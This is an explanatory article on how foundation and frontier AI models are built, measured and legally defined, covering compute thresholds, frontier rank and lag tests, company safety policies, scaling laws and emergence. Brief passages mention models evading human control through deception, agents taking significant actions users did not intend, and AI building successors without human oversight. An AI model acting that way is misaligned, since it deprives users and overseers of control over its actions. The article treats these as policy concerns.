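# Frontier and next-generation foundation models: what sets them apart and how law defines them

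## Foundation models and the names policymakers give the most advanced ones

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many different tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since 2023 governments have tried to single out the most capable ones for separate treatment because they believe these models raise problems that weaker ones do not. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, which the Institute for Law & AI published in 2024, describes this as one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government have mostly agreed. They have not agreed on a name for these models. "Frontier model", "dual-use foundation model", "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and "advanced AI system" have all been official terms somewhere, and since September 2026 US agencies have been under orders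 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

"Foundation model" is the oldest of the current terms. Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University introduced it in August 2021, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, for models "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of later tasks. They chose the word "foundation" to suggest something central but unfinished, on which others build. They also warned that when many products rest on one model, every product inherits that model's defects. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) accordingly divides AI developers into providers and adapters of foundation models. That division explains much of the regulatory interest, since rules for a few providers could reach a very large number of products.

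### How developers build one

A foundation model is a very large mathematical function. Its parameters, usually billions of adjustable numbers, determine its output for a given input. Pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, sets their values.

In outline, to train a language model, engineers gather text from websites, books and computer code, and software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything, which is what "self-supervision" means. If the model gave the right token a probability p, the penalty is −log p (with the natural logarithm), which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The training program then calculates which small change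 to each parameter would lower the penalty, makes those changes, and repeats the procedure over trillions of tokens. Text that ranges from court judgments to chemistry homework is hard to predict without some grasp of grammar, facts and argument, and the model acquires these without anyone specifying them.

Researchers were surprised to find that a foundation model can continue a pattern from a few worked examples in a user's query, without any change to its parameters. *Foundation models in brief* calls this "in-context learning" and notes that researchers had not observed it in smaller models trained on less data.

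A pretrained model only continues text. If asked a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers make the model useful through post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, they continue the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. *Foundation models in brief* points out that limited labelled data is enough to fit the model to a specific task. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from people who compare two replies, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Reinforcement learning used to be a minor final step, but it has taken a growing share of the total effort since developers began training models to reason at length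 before they answer.

### What training compute and benchmarks measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, uses the example of an abacus, where compute is roughly the number of times the beads move. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s, for floating-point operations per second, measures a machine's speed.

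A rule of thumb gives the size of a pretraining run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat below the level at which EU law starts to presume special risk. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those models N is the number in use.

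Compute is an input to a model, whereas a benchmark measures the model's performance on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a well-known benchmark from 2020, consists of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, so blind guessing earns about 25 per cent. By 2024 the best models scored so close to its ceiling that it hardly distinguished them any more, as usually happens with benchmarks. A score also depends on the set-up. The same model may do better with more time to reason (that is, more inference compute) or with access to a search engine, and if the questions leaked into its training data, the score partly reflects memory. Timing also matters for lawmakers, because developers can estimate compute before training begins, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* observes, but can run a benchmark only once they have a model to test.

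### Images, video and biology

The Stanford definition is not limited to language models. Bommasani and colleagues included the image generator DALL-E among their first examples, along with the language models BERT and GPT-3. Self-supervision is easy to apply to other kinds of data, because a program can hide part of an image, a video or a protein sequence and train a model to fill it in.

Sources differ on how broad the training data must be. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025), a review of models for medical scans, applies three criteria that it traces to the Stanford report: broad training data, self-supervised or unsupervised training, and a demonstrated ability to adapt to specialised tasks. The review is stricter than the Stanford report about training, which the report says only "generally" involves self-supervision, but looser about data, since models that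 work mainly with medical data can qualify. It also cites a 2023 US bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which sets a minimum of one billion parameters. An appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggests a narrower test, under which data are broad if they cover many economically or strategically useful tasks. A large crawl of the web counts as broad but weather data do not, and a model that only generates music has a much smaller range of uses. The appendix concedes that such vague ideas may not suit a legal text, and proposes that a regulator could instead list kinds of architecture, or behaviours such as competently answering questions on many topics.

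So many biologists would call a protein model a foundation model, but a lawyer might not. The first US definition of the most advanced models had this problem.

### The official vocabulary from 2023

The UK government adopted Stanford's term early, announcing £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023. Its announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, described foundation models as systems with broad abilities that learn from huge volumes of "text, images, video or audio", and set no minimum level of ability. The taskforce was to build up national capability and spread the use of safe and reliable models. Two months later, when the entrepreneur Ian Hogarth became its chair, the emphasis had shifted to safety. In the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth linked the job to the coming global summit on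 AI safety. In September 2023 the body was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, a narrower name that referred to the few most advanced models rather than to all models built in a certain way.

That autumn, three more bodies settled on their terms within four days. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". The same day, G7 leaders published a code of conduct under what they called the Hiroshima process. It was for organisations that develop "advanced AI systems", among them the most advanced foundation models. On 1 and 2 November, governments met at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration on risks at the "frontier" of AI. The declaration defined that frontier by comparison with the best models of the day, but it also included some narrow systems that could cause harm.

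The American term, "dual-use foundation model", had the most elaborate definition, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reproduces in full. Such a model had to be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision, contain at least tens of billions of parameters and apply across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws; and evading human control through deception. A model with such underlying abilities met the definition even if safeguards restricted the finished product.

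Some of these tests are hard to apply from outside. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) notes in passing that developers mostly do not disclose the parameter counts of their leading models. The order also contained an interim definition, based only on training compute, for use until the Department of Commerce wrote a detailed one. Its compute threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data than for other models. A model trained only on DNA and protein sequences would have trouble meeting the main definition, which calls for broad data and a wide range of contexts, but the interim definition covered it under the same name.

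In June 2023 the European Parliament wanted to impose duties on providers of "foundation models". The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead uses the term "general-purpose AI models", with an upper tier called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model enters that tier if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission may consider factors such as the quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users.

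The American term lasted only until January 2025, when President Trump revoked Order 14110. A further order that month required officials to review every action taken under Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2025). "Frontier" then replaced the earlier term in laws passed by California and New York, and the federal government adopted it on 2 June 2026 in the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. That order creates the status of "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) confers after classified tests of a model's cyber abilities. Developers' cooperation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a licence requirement.

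### "Next generation"

Politicians often speak of "next-generation" AI. The phrase could usefully mean a successor that will clearly beat the best existing model, but official use may carry little of that meaning. In the headline of an April 2023 announcement, the UK government promised an expert taskforce to help the country "build and adopt next generation of safe AI". The body of the announcement includes ChatGPT and Google Bard among these models, and both were already open to the public, so "next generation" here means new, or new to Britain. The government also said that a planned supercomputer would support "the next generation of AI innovation", which refers to future innovation in general and not to any particular model or level of ability.

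*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares five legal definitions, from the 2023 order, two versions of a vetoed California bill and the EU AI Act, and none of them uses "next-generation" either. Drafters cover future models by referring to development. Order 14110 put reporting duties on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a dual-use foundation model. The White House order of June 2026 lets developers ask the government whether "model(s) under development" meet its designation. Both wordings cover models before release, regardless of how far they will surpass current ones. A statute that relied on "next-generation" would have to specify which model a new one must surpass, at what, and by how much.

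### "Super intelligence"

"Superintelligence" had a fairly settled meaning before the US government repurposed it. In May 2026, Sexton used it for AI systems that will exceed human capability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used it in the same sense when they proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) presented as targeting one type of AI. The same day, *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described the president as rebranding all of AI with an "existing term of art".

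The White House's Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), made the rebranding official on 29 September 2026. Three days later, the law firm Wiley explained the order's effect in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order uses an existing legal definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which is broad enough to include an email spam filter. Statutes, regulations, contracts and earlier presidential orders keep their old wording, so the "covered frontier model" of June is still formally an AI model. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026)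 reports that the president's science adviser was given 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition.

Agencies quickly adopted the term "super intelligence". By 30 September the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had retitled a web page from 2017 *Super intelligence*, though the page still lists the agency's "AI Risk Management Framework". The National Science Foundation calls itself a major funder of "SI research" in *Super Intelligence*. On 4 October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). NIST's testing centre was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in May, but Reuters calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White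 House* (2026).

A press release by the NSA (2026), whose own unit is now the Super Intelligence Security Center, announces guidance on "SI control incidents", in which agents take significant actions that the user did not intend. The guidance is for organisations that train and test such agents today, and it does not presuppose machines that outperform humans. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the new name more aspirational than accurate. A more practical problem may be that federal language could drift away from state laws and international standards, which still say "AI", as Wiley's lawyers point out. If Congress ever debated the Sanders and Casar ban, it would be discussing a ban on something that, in the executive branch's vocabulary, includes spam filters.

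### A way of building, a rank or a danger

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the main legal terms are "not synonymous", though all address the same issue. The terms differ in scope and in what they describe. Some describe how developers make a model, some how it compares with other models, and some the harm it could do. Several combine these.

| Term | Official use | What brings a model into the group |
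|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | UK taskforce, April 2023 | How it is built: broad data, many uses |
| Dual-use foundation model | US order, October 2023; revoked January 2025 | How it is built, its size, and danger |
| Advanced AI system | G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Rank, with no stated test |
| Frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Rank; for some narrow systems, danger |
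| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | EU AI Act, 2024 | Generality and high capability |
| Covered frontier model | US order, June 2026 | Danger in one field, cyber operations |
| Super intelligence | US order, September 2026 | Being AI at all |

The names describe the tests behind them poorly. The EU's main criterion for "systemic risk" is high capability of any kind, although the term sounds like a finding of danger. The main definition in the American order of 2023 was narrower and required strong performance at dangerous tasks. To identify a "covered frontier model," the NSA tests for one dangerous skill, even though "frontier" suggests a general ranking.

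BERT, one of Stanford's original examples of a foundation model, dates from 2018 and is tiny by present standards. It is still a foundation model because that term depends on how a model was built, but it has not been at the frontier for years. The NSA could designate a mid-sized model with ordinary general knowledge as a covered frontier model if it were exceptionally good at finding software flaws, even if dozens of models outscored it on general benchmarks. In Europe, the same model might well stay outside the upper tier unless the Commission judged its impact to be equivalent.

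The G7 term also differs from most of the others in referring to systems rather than models. A system is a model together with what surrounds it, such as tools, memory, filters and an interface. Sexton classes products like OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which let a model operate a computer on its own, as agentic systems rather than frontier models. Sexton argues that rules written for models will therefore not cover these products, even though they bring risks that the model alone does not.

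## The frontier as a position relative to other models

Some definitions identify the most advanced models by comparing them with their rivals, so the frontier moves whenever someone builds a better model. Ravindran and colleagues found in November 2026 that "frontier AI" still had no single agreed definition, and they list "relative capability" as one of several competing approaches, alongside risk and training compute. Relative definitions also differ on how close to the best a model has to be and which rivals to compare it with.

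### Four definitions

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit of November 2023, defined its subject as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can handle many different tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". At the time this mainly meant large language models, but the wording does not depend on any technology, and the paper allows that later frontier systems may work differently. The word "today's" is a weakness because it could mean 2023, which would set a fixed standard that many models have since met, or the day someone applies the definition, which would make the standard rise as models improve.

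In May 2024 sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments at a follow-up summit in Seoul. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) repeats the British definition, but covers "models or systems" rather than models alone and compares them with "the most advanced models", omitting "today's". The commitments apply only to frontier models and systems. The signatories ranged from OpenAI and Google to IBM, Naver and Samsung Electronics, and it is very unlikely that all of them had a model that matched the best. On a strict reading, the commitments did not cover the models that a company behind the leaders was selling at the time.

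The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies, needed a definition of a frontier model to decide who could join. According to its *Our mission*, a general-purpose model qualifies if it outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months" on "a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments". The Forum deliberately made this definition broader than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute to its work.

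The most recent of the four definitions comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies. They use the term for "general-purpose AI models and systems" that are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" in performance on "a broad suite of general capability benchmarks". They chose capability over computing power or spending because it bears more directly on risk. They regard their definition as similar to the Forum's and say the main difference is that theirs includes systems. Two smaller differences can also change which models qualify. The Forum counts time from when a model goes into wide use, but the state of the art can advance before then. The Forum also includes tests for dangerous capabilities in its measure of performance, while the audit definition uses only general benchmarks.

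### Rank, lag and margin

These definitions take two forms, and company policies add a third. Here, s is the score of the model being tested, and B(t) is the best score in the comparison group at time t.

Rank: s ≥ B(now)

Lag: s ≥ B(now − L), where L is the permitted delay

Margin: s − p ≥ d, where p is the score of an earlier model and d the required gain

The British and Seoul definitions are rank tests, since they use the phrase "match or exceed". EU law also uses this phrase, with legal effect. The Forum and the auditing proposal use a lag of 12 months. A margin test measures the size of a step, so a model can pass it however far it is from the best model.

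Five invented models show how much the three forms can differ. Each came out on the first day of the month listed, and the comparison date is 1 December 2026. Cedar succeeds Ash, and Fir succeeds Cedar. The other two come from different developers. Every model not in the table scored below 60.

| Model | Released | Score out of 100 | Gain over developer's previous model | Rank | Lag (12 months) | Margin (10 points) |
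|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | March 2025 | 60 | 6 | No | No | No |
| Birch | October 2025 | 70 | 15 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cedar | May 2026 | 80 | 20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Elm | August 2026 | 66 | 16 | No | No | Yes |
| Fir | November 2026 | 83 | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |

Only Fir passes the rank test, because it has the top score. The threshold for the lag test is 70, the score of Birch, which was the best model a year earlier. Birch, Cedar and Fir all reach it. Birch, Cedar and Elm pass the margin test. Fir, the strongest of the five, fails it because it improved on Cedar by only three points, so no model passes all three tests.

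Rank is the least stable of the three. Cedar led the field for six months, then lost its place overnight without changing. A developer planning a new model cannot know whether it will be the best at release, since that depends on what rivals do in the meantime. Small measurement errors can also affect rank. If scores vary by three points between runs, Cedar sometimes "matches" Fir and sometimes does not, so a rank test with legal consequences would need a stated tolerance.

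A lag test is steadier, but its result depends heavily on the number of months. In the example, a six-month lag raises the bar to 80 and excludes Birch, while all five models qualify with a 24-month lag. Toner and Fist, drawing on workshops that two Washington research centres held in 2023, describe this as a choice between a "thin" frontier of models with unprecedented abilities or scale and a "thicker" one that also includes some models behind them.

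The pace of progress also changes how far a model can trail the leader and still qualify. In the example, the best score rose by 13 points in a year, so a model up to 13 points behind Fir qualifies. Had it risen by two points, a rival would have to be within two points. Brundage and colleagues warn that very few systems would remain in scope if general benchmark scores no longer rose quickly, and that faster progress would have the opposite effect. But the number of models within the narrower range could still grow, because a slowdown at the top gives followers time to catch up.

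### Margins in company rules

AI companies have used a new model's margin over earlier models to decide when it needs a fresh safety assessment. Their early policies measured this margin in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for one at every sixfold increase, and also after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A model met this standard if its improvement on tests in risky fields was equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar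 methods had accumulated. All three companies have since revised these policies, so the figures may not describe current practice.

The choice of multiple strongly affects how many assessments a rule requires. If effective compute grows 64-fold, a rule that requires an assessment at every doubling leads to six assessments, compared with three for a fourfold rule and two for a sixfold rule.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the multiple. Suppose a model needs a new assessment if it scores at least ten points above the baseline, and a developer releases models that score 60, 68, 76 and 84. If the baseline is always the previous model, none of the later models needs an assessment, although the total gain is 24 points. Anthropic's 2024 wording avoided this by comparing each new model with the last one that had gone through a full assessment. If that was the model that scored 60, the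 one that scores 76 is 16 points ahead and needs a new assessment. The clause on six months of improvements served a similar purpose, since a developer can make a model considerably stronger after pretraining without adding much compute.

### Amodei's waiting period

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed using a margin to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI models would build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon. There is already some evidence of acceleration. The evaluation non-profit METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines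 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Under the proposal, developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes this passage and Anthropic's own, much shorter commitment. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research to improve future models.

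The proposed law's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" requires a margin, but the passage gives neither its size nor the earlier model to measure it from. Anthropic's phrase "advances the frontier" is closer to a rank test, because any improvement on the best model, however small, would seem to count. In the example, Fir would trigger Anthropic's 14-day period because it set a new best score, but it would probably escape the proposed legal wait because it is only slightly better than Cedar. Anthropic also doesn't make clear whose frontier it means. If the comparison includes rivals' unreleased models, the company cannot tell whether its own model has advanced the frontier.

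Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from being unable to stop its AI, the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, but only if each generation exceeded the margin. A developer could avoid some of these longer waits by taking smaller steps, whereas a wait after every new best model creates an incentive to take fewer, larger steps. Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. The Straits Times likewise attributes the gap between the two figures to commercial pressure. Amodei defends the shorter wait on the grounds that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may extend the period.

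### Which rivals count

A rank or lag test needs a comparison group, but nobody can observe the obvious one, which is every model in existence. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers may use a dangerous system only internally or offer it only to certain customers. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Published comparisons usually cover the public frontier, which may be well behind the best model that exists. For example, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on language models that companies released between 2022 and October 2025.

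Suppose that Birch's developer finished a sixth model, Hazel, on 1 June 2026, that Hazel scores 92, and that the company uses it only for its own research. If the comparison group includes unreleased models, only Hazel passes the rank test, and Fir fails even though it is the strongest model that anyone else can use. A 12-month lag only postpones the problem. In June 2027 the bar would rise to 92, and every public model with a lower score would no longer qualify because of a model that outsiders had never seen and whose score they could not look up.

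Excluding unreleased models altogether would be worse, because the definition would then not cover Hazel. The Forum's wording avoids both problems. The model being tested does not have to be released, but it is compared only with models that have been in wide use for a year. Hazel therefore qualifies at once, without disqualifying any other model. A regulator would still have to learn that Hazel exists, which depends on duties that cover internal use.

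Under the Forum's approach, one company's release decisions can change the status of its rivals' models. On 1 December 2026, the approach gives the same result as the 12-month lag in the table, with Birch, Cedar and Fir qualifying. Suppose Birch's developer had offered it only to selected customers until February 2026. Ash would then be the only one of the five in wide use for a full year, and on a literal reading all five models would qualify. Four of them beat Ash, and Ash beats all *other* models that have been available for that long, of which there are none. Delaying Birch by four months would have made two models from other companies qualify.

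A rule's purpose can also determine the comparison group. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which restricted exports of the weights, or trained parameters, of advanced closed models. It applied to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, but it exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. Requiring a licence for a model weaker than one that anybody can download would achieve little. If Birch were the best open-weight model in the example, Elm could be exported without a licence, while Cedar and Fir would need one if they met the compute threshold. Each stronger open-weight release would have raised the level below which closed models were exempt, so a foreign competitor could have loosened American controls by publishing a good enough model.

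The rule was never really tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with countries that the rule had placed in a lower tier. Neither reason concerned the comparison with open-weight models, so the withdrawal is poor evidence on whether a threshold based on that comparison could work.

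### Models that lead in one field only

A single general score can hide an exceptional skill. Suppose the scores in the table average ten equally weighted tests, one of which measures the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Elm could score 90 on that test and about 63 on each of the other nine and still average 66. Even if it were the best model in the world at breaking into computers, it would fail both the rank test and the lag test.

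Counting a model as frontier if it leads on any test would not help much, because with enough tests almost every model leads on something. Somebody has to decide which fields matter. The Forum's definition begins to do this by mentioning high-risk capability assessments, but it requires a "range" of tests and does not specify whether leading on one is enough. Brundage and colleagues concede that their own definition misses systems with dangerous skills but poor general scores. They suggest one could add separate thresholds for particular risks, any one of which would be enough to classify a model as frontier.

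Specialised models pose the same difficulty more acutely, because all these definitions require a general-purpose model. The British discussion paper expressly excludes AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and the image generator DALL·E 3. But the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) explains that the summit's agenda, like its declaration, also included some narrow AI, so the government did not think its definition of frontier AI covered every system of concern. After their workshops, Toner and Fist similarly thought that governments would probably need to manage the risks of advanced narrow models too, but perhaps under different rules.

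### Models that lose their rank

Every model eventually falls behind newer ones, and under a relative definition it then no longer counts as a frontier model. The best reason to accept this comes from Brundage and colleagues, who argue that, other things being equal, people understand the most capable systems least well simply because they are new. After a year or two of wide use, researchers know much more about what a model can do and how people misuse it.

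The model still has the same abilities, however. If a score of 58 in the example is enough to help a novice carry out a serious attack, Ash was dangerous in March 2025 and is just as dangerous now. The 12-month lag test covered Ash for 19 months, until October 2026, a year after Birch overtook it. Elm is more capable than Ash, but the test covered it for only two months, because it came out later, in August 2026, and dropped out of the definition on the same day as Ash.

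If Elm's developer publishes its weights, the gap becomes more serious, because anyone can then run the model and remove its safeguards. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* judged in 2023 that open-source models would almost certainly keep improving behind the frontier, so dangerous abilities can reach the public through models that no rank test covers.

Toner and Fist noted that a line fixed at a certain level of risk would eventually include models far behind the state of the art. They preferred a moving frontier, but for the modest purpose of giving governments a better view of where general-purpose AI is heading. They suggested starting with a register in which developers report the compute, test results and safety practices of their most advanced models. For that purpose, it does little harm if old models drop out, since the government has already collected the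 information. Dropping old models from security requirements does more harm, because a thief who steals the weights of Ash gets the same abilities whether or not Birch has overtaken it.

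## Whether a new generation differs in degree or in kind

Much of the case for special rules on next-generation models rests on the expectation that a new model will do things its predecessors could not do at all, and that nobody can predict which things. If that is right, officials can learn little about next year's models by testing this year's, but if new models mostly do the same things better, they can extrapolate from past trends and prepare. Researchers have argued about this since 2022, at first with very little data and now with more than three years of comparable scores.

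### Scaling laws

A model's loss is its average training penalty, −log p for each token, on text it has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a smooth curve, called a power law, as parameters, data or compute grow. Their exponent for compute was about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute divides the loss by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, which lowers it by about 11 per cent.

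Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a fuller formula to hundreds of training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because most sentences can continue in several ways. The second and third terms are the extra loss from a limited number of parameters and from limited training text, respectively. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

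For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.690 + 0.074 + 0.094 = 1.858. Ten times the parameters and ten times the text take a hundred times the compute, and the formula then gives 1.690 + 0.034 + 0.049 = 1.773. The typical probability that the model assigns to the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 15.6 to 17.0 per cent. Both models are far larger than any in the study, so these figures only illustrate the formula.

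Scaling laws have also needed correction. Kaplan's fit favoured very large models trained on relatively little text, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow roughly in proportion. They projected that the compute DeepMind had spent on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, would have been best used on a model with 40 billion. According to the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), the correction showed that many models of the time were too big and under-trained.

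Even an accurate forecast of the loss would not show what a model can do, because the loss is an average over every kind of text. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem, and that a new model assigns the right answer a probability of 99 per cent, up from 10 per cent for the old model. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.3, but the overall loss falls by only 0.00023, which is too little to notice on a loss curve.

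### The emergence dispute

Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, described this combination of "predictable loss" and "unpredictable specific capabilities" as a problem for policy. In one of their examples, three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right, the 13-billion version 8 per cent, and the 175-billion version 80 per cent. They believed that predictable improvement attracts investment, since developers know a bigger model will be better overall, but that its unpredictable capabilities make the consequences of releasing it hard to anticipate.

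A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the phenomenon its usual name. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and concluded that researchers could not predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. In practice they looked for tasks on which models performed at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it.

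Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), all-or-nothing measures such as exact match show sharp jumps, while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly with scale. For example, if a model gets each step of a ten-step task right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

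| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of ten | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

The first improvement raises the accuracy of each step more than the second does, but it raises the share of fully correct answers only modestly, while the second looks like a breakthrough on that measure. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model would have about a 91 per cent chance of scoring zero, so researchers would probably report that it lacked the ability altogether. They could have anticipated the improvement if they had recorded the accuracy of each step.

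This argument is more convincing about whether jumps in ability can be predicted than about whether they matter. A computer program with one wrong line in ten may not run, so an all-or-nothing score is the right one for its user, and the useful ability does arrive quickly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a binary measure but improves continuously on a finer one. For a regulator, the label matters far less than whether anyone was measuring the gradual improvement beforehand, which requires knowing which task to worry about.

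In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) objected that smooth measures can mislead too. Schaeffer's group used the Brier score, among other measures. It adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that is always certain of option A scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75, half as much, though neither model has learned anything about the questions.

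"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" found that some abilities stayed at chance level until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even on continuous measures. It therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size. This would make new abilities somewhat more predictable, since loss is predictable, but researchers can identify the threshold only after some model has passed it.

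There is also at least one proven case of a real discontinuity. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents a retrieval task that a transformer, the usual design for language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, whichever metric is used. The task is artificial, however, and nobody knows how many practical abilities work this way. Lu and colleagues, according to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), instead attribute supposedly emergent abilities to in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. On that account, a larger model gets better at using examples in the prompt, which improves its results on many tests at once.

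### What combined capability scores show

A single benchmark is a poor guide to long trends, because models tend to go from near zero to near perfect on it within a few years. Ho and colleagues found a way to join many benchmarks into one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and the research group Epoch AI publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, item-response theory, comes from exam scoring. It estimates an ability θ for each model, and a difficulty b and a slope a for each test, so that the chance of success is

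P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When a is 1, a model succeeds half the time if its ability equals the difficulty, 73 per cent of the time if its ability is one unit higher, and 88 per cent if it is two units higher. Results from models that took both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one place the two benchmarks on the same scale. Epoch fixes that scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

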